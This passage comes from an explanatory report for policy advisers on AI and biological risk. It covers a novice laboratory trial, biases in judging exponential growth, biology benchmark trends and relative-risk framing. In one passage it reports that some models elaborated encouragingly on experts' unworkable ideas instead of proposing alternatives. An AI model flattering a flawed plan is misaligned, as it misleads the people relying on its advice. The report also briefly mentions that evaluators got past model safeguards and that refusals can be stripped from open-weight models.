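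For the core sequence, the model gave an estimate of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The difference between four successes and five counts as mostly noise in the model, and the estimate depends more on the individual tasks, four of which favoured the AI group. The 1.42 figure is a prediction for a new task of the same general kind. The model gives about an 86% chance that AI would help with such a task.

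That prediction is reliable only if the tasks have enough in common. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions from AI for cell culture, but in molecular cloning the models often gave them wrong answers. If AI helps with one task and not with another, an average describes neither well. The tasks were also linked, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of AI on a task from the effects of who attempted it and when.

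These estimates are easy to mix up. The 1.4-fold figure refers to success on a whole task, but *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, describes it as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The researchers analysed progress through the steps separately. Active Site's plain-language account gives completion rates of 5% and 7%, followed by a "best estimate" of 0.69 to 2.4. That matches the range from the pooled model, but readers could easily take it for the interval around those two rates. The interval for the registered outcome and the range for a typical task also both happen to end at 2.62.

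### Why the registered outcome carries more weight

The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not later swap it for one that gave a more interesting answer. The changes they did make included switching to a statistical test better suited to small numbers and lowering the pass mark for virus production. They made both of these before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have used them to favour either group.

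The pooled model, which they added later, had no such protection. They compared four versions and chose the one that best predicted data it had not been fitted to. The other three gave broadly similar overall estimates, which is reassuring. But researchers who have seen an inconclusive result can nearly always find another reasonable way to analyse the data, and some of those analyses will look more favourable by chance.

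The same caution applies to the trial's one significant difference in task success. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, versus 63% of those without it. The researchers had planned this analysis, but they also tested the other tasks and did not adjust for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of five unrelated tasks, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would show a significant benefit.

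The pooled estimate is still a reasonable best guess about mid-2025 models, and it suggests a clear hypothesis for the next trial, whose researchers could register a pooled measure as their main outcome. Until someone does, an adviser who leads with "AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful" is presenting an exploratory result as the main finding.

### Two misleading summaries

The trial data do not justify concluding either that AI helps or that it doesn't. People who think the risk is exaggerated may still summarise the trial as "AI does not help," even though the interval includes a doubling and the AI group did better on most individual tasks.

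*Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* describes one drawback of keeping the question open, that researchers may waste time and money looking for an effect that does not exist. For AI uplift, that would mean more trials, costing perhaps a few million dollars. Closing the question too early could lead governments and developers to drop safeguards they turn out to need. The second mistake seems much worse to me only if the safeguards are cheap, so officials should weigh their cost too.

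The study was too small to detect a doubling of the success rate, but it ruled out a 15-point gain, which experts had considered likely. Planners of the next trial can also use its success rate for novices without AI to choose a sensible number of participants. People who are worried about the risk may say the study was too small to matter, but few of them would have said so if it had found 21 successes with AI and nine without, as the forecasts implied.

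Neither summary addresses how dangerous AI is. The trial involved novices, and AI might help someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one problem more than it helps a novice, or less. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who worked on the trial, calls for pilot studies of uplift to experts and warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. Rodriguez and colleagues argue from the participants' transcripts that later models could also give a different result.

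### How researchers judge null results

Even trained researchers tend to undervalue null results. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 economists to assess short descriptions of studies, including a trial of $8,000 grants for students from low-income families. Some economists read that the grants had raised the degree completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, which was statistically significant. Others read that the increase was 1.1 points, which was not significant. The sample size and the precision of the estimate were the same in both versions.

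The economists thought that studies with null results were 14 percentage points less likely to be published, and rated them lower in quality and importance. Journal editors penalised them about as much as PhD students did. The penalty grew by about six points when the economists were told that experts had predicted a large effect, as experts had for the Active Site trial.

In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers rated null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise than significant ones, even though the two were equally precise. This looks like a reasoning error, since an estimate near zero can be as precise as a large one. Readers would be partly right to give the Active Site trial's result less weight, though, because its estimate is imprecise.

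The penalty on perceived quality was about a third of a standard deviation larger when Chopra and colleagues reported p-values instead of standard errors, which show how precise an estimate is. The penalty on the chance of publication was 3.7 points larger, but that difference was not statistically significant.

These were economists judging academic papers. Ministers may well make the opposite mistake and take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Both mistakes come from treating a result as simply significant or not. Reporting an estimate with a range should help prevent both, though the BBC experiment by van der Bles and colleagues did not test whether readers drew the right conclusion when the range included no change.

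### Two sentences for a minister

An adviser with time for only two sentences could say:

In a 2025 laboratory trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 with only the internet completed all three core tasks, so AI did not produce the large gain forecasters expected. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles this low success rate, and it did not test newer AI models, trained scientists or the other steps in an attack.

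"In a 2025 laboratory trial" shows how old the evidence is and that people did physical work. The counts show the minister how few people succeeded in either group, which "5.2% and 6.6%" would partly hide. Using counts also avoids the ambiguous word "significant".

The data show at most that AI did not bring the large gain that forecasters expected. The adviser should have the forecasters' figures ready, because "large" is vague without a number.

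The phrase "too small to rule out a doubling" keeps the minister from concluding that AI does not help. "That low success rate" helps prevent alarm, because nearly nine in ten novices would still be unable to finish if the rate doubled. The final clause separates the trial's result from the question of danger and identifies what further evidence the minister should ask for.

The 1.4-fold estimate is left out because explaining where it came from would take a third sentence. If the minister asks whether AI helped at all, the adviser can answer that AI may have helped modestly with individual tasks, according to an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

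## Why do people underestimate exponential growth?

A minister needs to know the trend in AI capability as well as its current level, but most people are poor at judging where a fast trend leads. Suppose some measure of AI capability stands at 1 today and doubles every four months. It will reach 8 in a year and 64 in two. A reader who saw it rise from 0.5 to 1 over the last four months, and assumes it will keep adding 0.5 every four months, expects 2.5 in a year and 4 in two, which are about a third and a sixteenth of the true figures.

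A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each period. The measure here doubles every four months. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate such growth, often by extending it in a straight line. The error is easy to miss at first because it is small: when the measure rises from 1 to 2 in four months, the reader expects 1.5.

### The first experiments

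The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the founding experiments in 1975. They showed people five yearly values, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what the value would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000 if that growth continues. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

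Wagenaar and Timmers' *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises a simple formula that fitted the participants' answers. If the true growth factor is e^b per step, people behave as if it were α·e^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is usually below 0.2. They multiply, but by far too small a factor. In the series above, b is 1, so someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and forecasts about 400. Extending the last yearly rise in a straight line gives about 610, so the two descriptions of the bias lead to similar forecasts. The same α and β would turn the AI example's 8 and 64 into 1.5 and 2.3.

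These answers are not all necessarily errors, because an exponential is not the only curve that fits the five numbers. The simplest polynomial that fits 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 gives about 4,400 for the tenth year, a fifth of the exponential answer. Someone who reasoned that way would count among the 90%, though the forecast would be defensible. But this can't explain why two-thirds of participants answered below 2,200, and later researchers still found the bias when they told people the growth rate.

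Showing people more data points did not improve their forecasts. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same rise as three, five or seven numbers, and those who saw three gave forecasts roughly three times as high as those who saw seven. They argue that people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as more numbers fill the same range. Seeing fewer numbers made the students more willing to write down a large number, but no more sensitive to growth. An adviser who adds every new AI model to a chart might therefore make the trend look slower, although this experiment used lists of numbers, not charts.

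Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudged decreasing series much less than increasing ones, and that about a quarter of participants who saw the decreasing series as numbers extrapolated them correctly. An adviser can sometimes use this, for instance by reporting the falling price of a given capability.

### Debts and infections

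The bias also appears outside the laboratory. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) analysed surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. The surveys asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expected to repay $1,200 might say 20%. The true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for many other household characteristics.

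Few studies of the bias measure real decisions like these. But the researchers only observed the households and did not change anyone's understanding, so some other trait could explain both the errors and the debts. Working out an interest rate from instalments is also a different task from forecasting a trend.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study how people judge exponential growth in a setting closer to a public warning. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of American adults, run in the second half of March 2020. Each had more than 500 participants, according to a press summary on the Therapy Toronto website. In the first study, people guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. On average their guesses rose in nearly a straight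 line and underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

Their guesses about the epidemic were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. People can therefore overestimate the level and still miss the trend, so an adviser who corrects only the level might leave them less worried than before.

Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus, though their study could not test that explanation.

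### Doubling times and dates

A writer can describe the same growth as "19% a month" or as "doubling every four months". Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested which wording people understand better. In March 2020 they gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, a scenario with 974 infections. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Either way, cases would reach about a million in 30 days. Protective measures would slow growth to 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days, and hold cases to about 13,000 over the same period.

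Schonger and Sele also varied the question. Half the students estimated how many cases there would be in 30 days and how many the measures would prevent. The others estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases and how much time the measures would gain. Nobody was supposed to use a calculator.

| Wording of growth | Question asked | Underestimated the fast growth | Underestimated the benefit of measures |
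|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Number of cases | 90% | 94% |
| Doubling time | Number of cases | 67% | 87% |
| Daily growth rate | Time | 42% | 44% |
| Doubling time | Time | 21% | 36% |

Some students were asked to forecast a number of cases, and the correct answer was about a million. Their median forecast was 15,000 when they were given the growth rate and 256,000 when they were given the doubling time. The doubling time helped a lot, but the median forecast was still only about a quarter of the correct answer.

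Asking how long it would take to reach a million cases helped more. The median student correctly answered 30 days. That could have been luck, since a month is a natural guess, but the students also did well with slow growth, where the correct answer of 80 days was less obvious. Their median answer was 80 days when they were given doubling times and 90 when they were given growth rates.

For a slowly growing epidemic, students given doubling times even slightly overestimated cases, with a median estimate of 15,000 against a true figure of 13,000. A later paper by the same researchers, *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), reports identical figures for this question, apparently from the same students, so it does not count as a replication.

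When Schonger and Sele asked for numbers of cases, most students thought protective measures would prevent even fewer cases than their own forecasts implied. A student who predicted 50,000 cases without measures and 10,000 with them might say that the measures would prevent only 20,000. Officials who think this way would undervalue a policy that slows growth. A briefing on AI safeguards could state the delay instead. If a safeguard lengthened a doubling time from four months to eight, 64-fold growth would take four years instead of two.

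Telling people about the bias is not enough to correct it. Over 80% of the students asked to estimate case numbers believed that other participants had guessed too low, yet most of them guessed too low themselves. According to research that Lammers and colleagues cite, the bias persists even when people are paid for accurate answers or have more mathematical training, so an adviser should not assume that a well-educated minister does not have it.

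### Working through the steps

Lammers and colleagues had more success with instructions. In their second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week curved upwards more than those of participants who had not read the instructions, but still fell short of the true growth. Awareness of the bias alone did not help the Swiss students, so these instructions may have worked because they also gave the doubling time.

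In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. Half then directly forecast the number for day 15. The other half first estimated the number for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, and their forecasts for day 15 were about 2.7 times as high as the first group's.

Wagenaar and Timmers had found instead that going year by year made no difference. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. In the older experiments, people had to infer the growth factor from the data, and they applied the same factor, which was much too small, at every step. Lammers's participants knew the factor, and each step lasted exactly one doubling time, so they only had to double the previous number. Breaking growth into steps probably helps only when the writer supplies the growth factor and chooses steps that match it.

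### Linear and logarithmic charts

On a linear chart, equal distances up the side stand for equal amounts, and exponential growth appears as a curve that gets steeper. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the gap from 1 to 8 is as large as the gap from 8 to 64, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. This should make it easier to forecast. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that their forecasts of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. Underestimation of exponential trends was smaller when the scale was logarithmic, when the data were less noisy, and among people who knew more mathematics.

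*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler et al., 2021) found a similar advantage for logarithmic charts when 122 people each forecast 20 epidemic curves. Participants underestimated most when they saw linear charts of epidemics that were further along, while their forecasts from logarithmic charts were often close to the target.

But a reader who extends a line accurately may still misunderstand what it means. Someone used to linear charts could see a straight line on a logarithmic chart and conclude that growth is steady and manageable. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* (2023) reports an experiment in which either a linear or a logarithmic scale could mislead people when used in the wrong context. A short lesson was more helpful to participants with more mathematical education. For a minister with two minutes for a page, a small table with one row per doubling is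 probably safer than either chart. Wagenaar and Timmers note that people extrapolated better from tables than from graphs.

### From understanding to action

Doubling times, questions about time and logarithmic charts all improved people's estimates, but the researchers who tested them did not measure whether anyone acted differently. Lammers and colleagues asked about attitudes, but did not check whether participants then stayed at home. Both the short instructions and the worked steps led to a statistically significant increase in support for social distancing, and the worked steps appeared to do this by raising people's forecasts.

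The best evidence on behaviour comes from personal finance. Schonger and Sele cite an experiment with retirement income projections to argue that the bias affects what people do. But savers live with the consequences of their own choices, while a minister who restricts an AI model burdens other people and has to defend the decision.

These studies also help answer whether people respond more to news of a trend than to news of a level, which matters for uplift. In the third study by Lammers and colleagues, both groups knew the level and the doubling time, but the group that worked through the consequences made much higher forecasts and supported distancing more. So stating a growth rate beside a level is not enough to make people account for the trend. The study did not compare a message about the trend alone with one about the level alone.

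The psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton study a related idea, "dynamic norms", in which people are told that a habit is becoming more common instead of how common it is now. People may take up a habit that is spreading even before most others have it. Risk warnings are very different, because dynamic norms work through other people's example, and an official who reads that AI models are improving has nobody to imitate. An official might still respond to a trend because it leaves less time to prepare, but experiments on habits do not test that.

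### When the curve is about to flatten

Correcting this bias can lead people to overestimate growth instead. By the end of March 2020, the United States had about 200,000 confirmed cases. Someone who had learned that cases double every three days, and applied that rule for another 15 days, would have predicted 6.4 million by the middle of April. The country did not pass one million until late April, so even a forecast of no further growth would have been closer.

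Epidemics slow down because people change their behaviour and because the virus runs out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, acknowledge that most exponential processes eventually meet such limits, and that a logistic curve may describe the long run better. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. The table compares a quantity that keeps doubling every four months with one that starts at nearly the same rate but cannot exceed 100:

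| | Now | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Levels off at 100 | 1 | 7.5 | 39 | 84 |

After one year, the exponential curve and the curve with a ceiling differ by about 6%, which measurement error could easily hide. After three years, the exponential curve is six times higher. Past data alone may therefore not show which curve a quantity is on, and a forecaster needs some other reason to expect a ceiling or rule one out. Sometimes the reason is obvious, as with a test score that cannot go above 100%. For other measures of AI capability, experts disagree about where the limits are.

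An adviser can guard against both errors by making the forecast conditional:

This measure has doubled about every four months. If that continues, it will be twice as high in four months, four times as high in eight and eight times as high in a year. If the doubling time lengthened to six months, it would be only four times as high as today in a year.

The second sentence gives the figure after each doubling, so readers don't have to calculate it. The third describes a specific slowdown because "growth could slow" would leave readers to guess by how much, as the verbal hedge did in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

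## What does a rising capability trend say about risk?

To infer a higher risk of attacks from a forecast of AI capability, an adviser has to assume that higher test scores mean better advice, that better advice lets novices do more in the laboratory, and that more capable novices make attacks more likely. Each assumption is plausible, but a chart of test scores is not direct evidence for any of them.

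### How fast have biology scores risen?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares their answers with those of people with biology PhDs. The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which many questions include images. In the table, the comparisons with virologists come from the VCT and everything else comes from AISI.

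| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Models score about 40% below biology PhDs on open-ended questions |
| Early 2024 | A model beats the PhDs on those questions for the first time |
| Mid-2024 | A model beats experts at written troubleshooting |
| Late 2024 | Models begin to write feasible laboratory protocols |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's o3 outscores 94% of expert virologists |
| Mid-2025 | Models beat experts at troubleshooting from images |
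| Late 2025 | The best models are up to 60% above the PhDs on open-ended questions and almost 90% above experts at troubleshooting |
| April 2026 | A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscores every virologist who took the test |

AISI does not appear to have published a second edition in 2026, so its series ends with models from October 2025. In June 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard covering nine companies over more than three years, and reported that scores were still rising.

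VCT scores are clearly rising, but their exact values are less certain. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a score of 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any other model it had tested. A month later, the Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models. These results may come from different versions of the test, or from the same test run differently. SecureBio describes a test of 322 questions, while Reflection describes one of 279 and used only the 107 that need no images. A trend line should use scores from one tester and one version of the test.

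The way refusals are scored can even reverse a trend. On World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, below the older GPT-5.2 (56.2%) and GPT-5.4 (57.2%). But the older models refused about 16% of the questions, and SecureBio left those out of their scores. If refusals counted as wrong answers, the older models' scores would drop to about 47% and 48%, and GPT-5.5 would have the highest score of the three.

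Tests also have a maximum score. Experts scored 44% on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, so a perfect model would score only 127% higher than the experts, and the best models already score almost 90% higher. Scores on that test will soon have to rise more slowly, even if the models keep improving.

### How the starting date changes the rate

A growth rate depends on where the measurement starts. METR publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon doubled every 89 days counting from 2024, but every 196 days counting from 2019. At the first rate, the horizon grows 17-fold in a year, and at the second, less than fourfold. Neither rate is wrong, but an adviser who quotes one should say which years it covers and why those years were chosen.

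These time horizons mainly measure software tasks, so they are not evidence about biology. AISI's summary states that performance "in some areas" is doubling every eight months, which a hurried reader could take to include biology, but that figure comes from the length of cyber tasks. AISI gives no doubling time for biology, where its results are mostly scores relative to experts. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the cyber rate had become faster.

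### Do higher scores mean better advice?

AISI found some evidence that AI capabilities carry over to the real world. It had people without a scientific background write protocols for a virology experiment, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of those with only the internet. AISI also tested a selection of AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible. The summary of a SecureBio researcher's talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, treats similar checks as confirmation that these capabilities carry over. That goes too far for beginners, who can fail even with a good protocol.

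Most tests also give the model a clear question, which a confused novice may not be able to do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what the next step should be. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the models already had the knowledge they needed. Novices, unlike experienced scientists, usually can't give such hints.

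The marking criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could have lost marks. Developers have similar doubts about their own tests. In November 2026 OpenAI released a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests rely on images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

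According to the Hindustan Times report, Anthropic's evaluators found that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the company's models often responded by elaborating on it encouragingly instead of suggesting an alternative. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, pointed out in the same report that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. So rising scores probably mean better answers to well-posed questions, but they are weaker evidence of better help for someone who doesn't know what to ask.

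### Where the trial's participants went wrong

Records from the Active Site trial show where some of the advice failed. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked closely at molecular cloning, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any physical work. AI should have been especially useful for that choice, because people could make it entirely on a computer.

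Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what participants used in their final attempt and found that 33 had the right materials, and 29 of those had also used a workable method. On this count, 31 of the 60 lacked the right materials or a workable method before the physical work began, and 17 had both but still failed. The trial team had coded 56 people as choosing correctly, which suggested that 44 had failed at the physical work, but many people had requested several items, of which only some were right.

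This weakens the argument that novices failed because they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how many would have succeeded with better advice. If the other 31 had also chosen correctly and then done as well as the 29, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose well may also be better in the laboratory. The recount also does not isolate the effect of AI, because people with only the internet could have made the same mistakes.

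Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. The 2026 models also handle poorly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. If these accounts are right, the null result depended partly on faults that developers have since fixed.

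But only a trial with the new models can measure how much uplift, if any, their better answers provide. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for late 2026.

Evidence on whether people who use AI more get better results is mixed. AISI reports that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks with AI, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, people who relied heavily on AI did no better than those who used it sparingly, according to the Hindustan Times. Neither pattern shows what effect AI had, because participants chose how much to use it. Keen people may use it more and also work harder, while people who are stuck may turn to it most often.

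### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Better advice helps a novice less if the main obstacle is skill that nobody can write down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think the primary barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. A student can need more than 50 attempts even to move small amounts of liquid accurately, and a beginner whose experiment fails may have no idea why.

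Olvera's main historical example is again Aum Shinrikyo, which also tried to use anthrax. The cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop, but nobody was harmed. Olvera attributes this to a series of errors that people experienced in those particular steps could have caught.

Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole protocol reliably and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures, they estimate, takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest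 route to misuse does not require it.

They argue that the basics are within reach, citing an estimated 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. These numbers show that many people can learn the skills, but most of those students presumably had teachers and a working laboratory, so we can't conclude that people could learn them alone.

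Despite the word "myth" in the title of Jia's article, both sides think that judgement takes years to develop. The main questions are how much judgement the simplest dangerous project requires and whether AI can replace a mentor in supplying it. Aum's failure does not settle these questions, because an AI assistant that could spot errors might have helped the cult, or it might have encouraged a bad plan.

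The Active Site trial gives each side some support. Most participants managed the pipetting warm-up and cell culture without being taught those techniques, which fits the view that beginners can learn basic skills within weeks. Very few completed all three core tasks, which fits Olvera's view that whole projects are much harder than their parts. But the reanalysis showed that many cloning failures began with a wrong choice on paper, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the low completion rate.

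Automation might eventually do some of the laboratory work that novices would otherwise have to do themselves. Olvera argues that novices could not use today's automated laboratories as general tools, because experts have to calibrate them for each new workflow. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also calls the gap between AI's computing abilities and physical laboratory work a significant constraint. Developers are starting to test how much of this work models can do without human help. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an evaluation in which a model had to complete as much of a laboratory workflow as it could by itself, using harmless organisms. The evaluation was a simulation, so it may have left out many of the physical problems that Olvera thinks matter most.

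### From laboratory success to an attack

Even a clear rise in novices' success would not show how much likelier an attack had become. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to put numbers on this by surveying 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known. They first predicted how many participants would complete the core tasks:

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI and internet |
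|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but overestimated novices the most, whether or not the novices had AI. There were only 17 virologists, so the exact gap is uncertain. The result is still a reason not to rely on scientists' intuitions about how easy or hard their work is for beginners.

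The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

That is a small revision given how far off their forecasts of the trial had been. One likely reason is that the trial did not study laboratory accidents or trained scientists, which can also cause outbreaks. The change was also small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the original survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

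Forecasters expected risk to rise with success in the laboratory, but more slowly. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of participants in a future trial completed the core tasks, and 1.3% if half did.

The forecasters expected progress in the laboratory to be slow. After seeing the results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The institute notes that AI test scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, so these predictions may be too low. But if they are right and the internet group's success rate stays at 6.6%, even in 2030 a trial of the same size would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant benefit from AI. A second null result would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

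Test scores also don't measure whether an attacker could get a model to help. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's refusals probably limit what novices can get from it, but that the model might still help experienced people. Safeguards can improve along with the models. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but its experts needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

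Those protections matter less once a similar model is released with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's tendency to refuse, and cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If that gap holds, safeguards on the best closed models give governments limited time to prepare.

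### When to show a trend beside a level

A capability trend is worth showing when the measured level of uplift is out of date and the trend tracks something that could have changed it. Both are true here, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and wrong advice was one reason people failed. An official deciding on safeguards that will take a year to introduce needs to know that models now give better answers on biology tests, even though nobody has shown that this helps novices.

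The main message should leave out trends from other fields. Citing METR's 89-day doubling time would make AI capability in biology seem to be growing at a rate that nobody has measured there. The message should also leave out trends on tests where models are close to the maximum score, because a flat line could wrongly reassure people.

The caveat has to name the missing link. "Test scores may not reflect real-world risk" is too vague, because an official can't tell which part of the argument is in doubt. AISI's warning that its report "should not be read as a forecast" is correct, but it doesn't explain what evidence a forecast would need. An adviser could instead write:

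In a mid-2025 laboratory trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. One of the models they used had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test, and by April 2026 a newer model had outscored all of them. Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial showing whether novices do better with the newer models.

The official learns from the second sentence that a model with a very high test score has already failed to give people a detectable benefit in a trial. Without that sentence, the jump from 94% to 100% could look like proof that the trial no longer matters. The trial does not prove that the next jump will also bring no detectable benefit, because newer models may no longer make the mistakes that held people back.

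A follow-up trial would let advisers report a trend in uplift itself, but their estimate of it would be rough if as few people succeed as in the first trial.

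## When do relative figures mislead?

An adviser can report how much AI helps as a ratio or as a difference, and the choice can affect how worried a minister is. Suppose AI raised novices' success rate at some task from 1% to 3%. The relative change is a tripling, and the absolute change is a gain of two percentage points. Natural frequencies give the counts behind both, which here are 1 success per 100 novices without AI and 3 per 100 with it. A rise from 20% to 60% is also a tripling, but it adds 40 percentage points, so "AI tripled the success rate" could describe either case.

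### The 1995 pill scare

On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried about twice the risk of a blood clot in a vein as older pills. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. The relative increase was 100%, and the absolute increase was 1 in 7,000.

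Many women stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer cites estimates of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year and £4–6 million in extra costs for the health service. The Independent reported that the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 in June 1996. Pregnancy raises the risk of clots more than either kind of pill does, so some of the women who stopped ended up with a higher risk of clots.

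Abortions might have risen without the warning, so Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, compared pregnancies that began shortly before it with those that began shortly after. They estimate that the warning raised conceptions by about 7% and abortions by about 9%, mostly among women under 25 of lower socioeconomic status.

Gigerenzer argues that reporting the absolute increase would have prevented the panic. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and the wording was not the only problem. Mansour and Szarewski report in *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (1999) that the regulator issued its warning before the scientific papers came out. Many doctors received their letter about it only after the media had reported the story, so they may have known no more than the women who called them that day.

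### How people respond to each format

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording. *A meta-analysis of the effects of presenting treatment benefits in different formats* (Covey, 2007) combined 31 experiments and found that people judged treatments more favourably when they read about relative risks. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed over 100 studies and also found that relative differences influenced people more.

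In 2011, Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies for the medical research network Cochrane. Their review, *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, found that relative figures made a benefit seem 0.41 standard deviations larger than absolute figures did, and 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive. Health professionals responded much like everyone else. People understood the two formats about equally well (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations), so many readers can apparently interpret a relative figure correctly and still find it more convincing.

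Relative figures can mislead even doctors. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom misunderstood the claim that breast cancer screening reduced deaths by 25%. Most of those who got it wrong thought that screening 1,000 women would save 250 lives, when the best estimate was about one. Natural frequencies can help with problems like this. *Communicating study results to our patients* cites an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 1 of 24 physicians solved a clinical problem when it was stated in probabilities, and 16 of 24 solved it when it was stated in natural frequencies.

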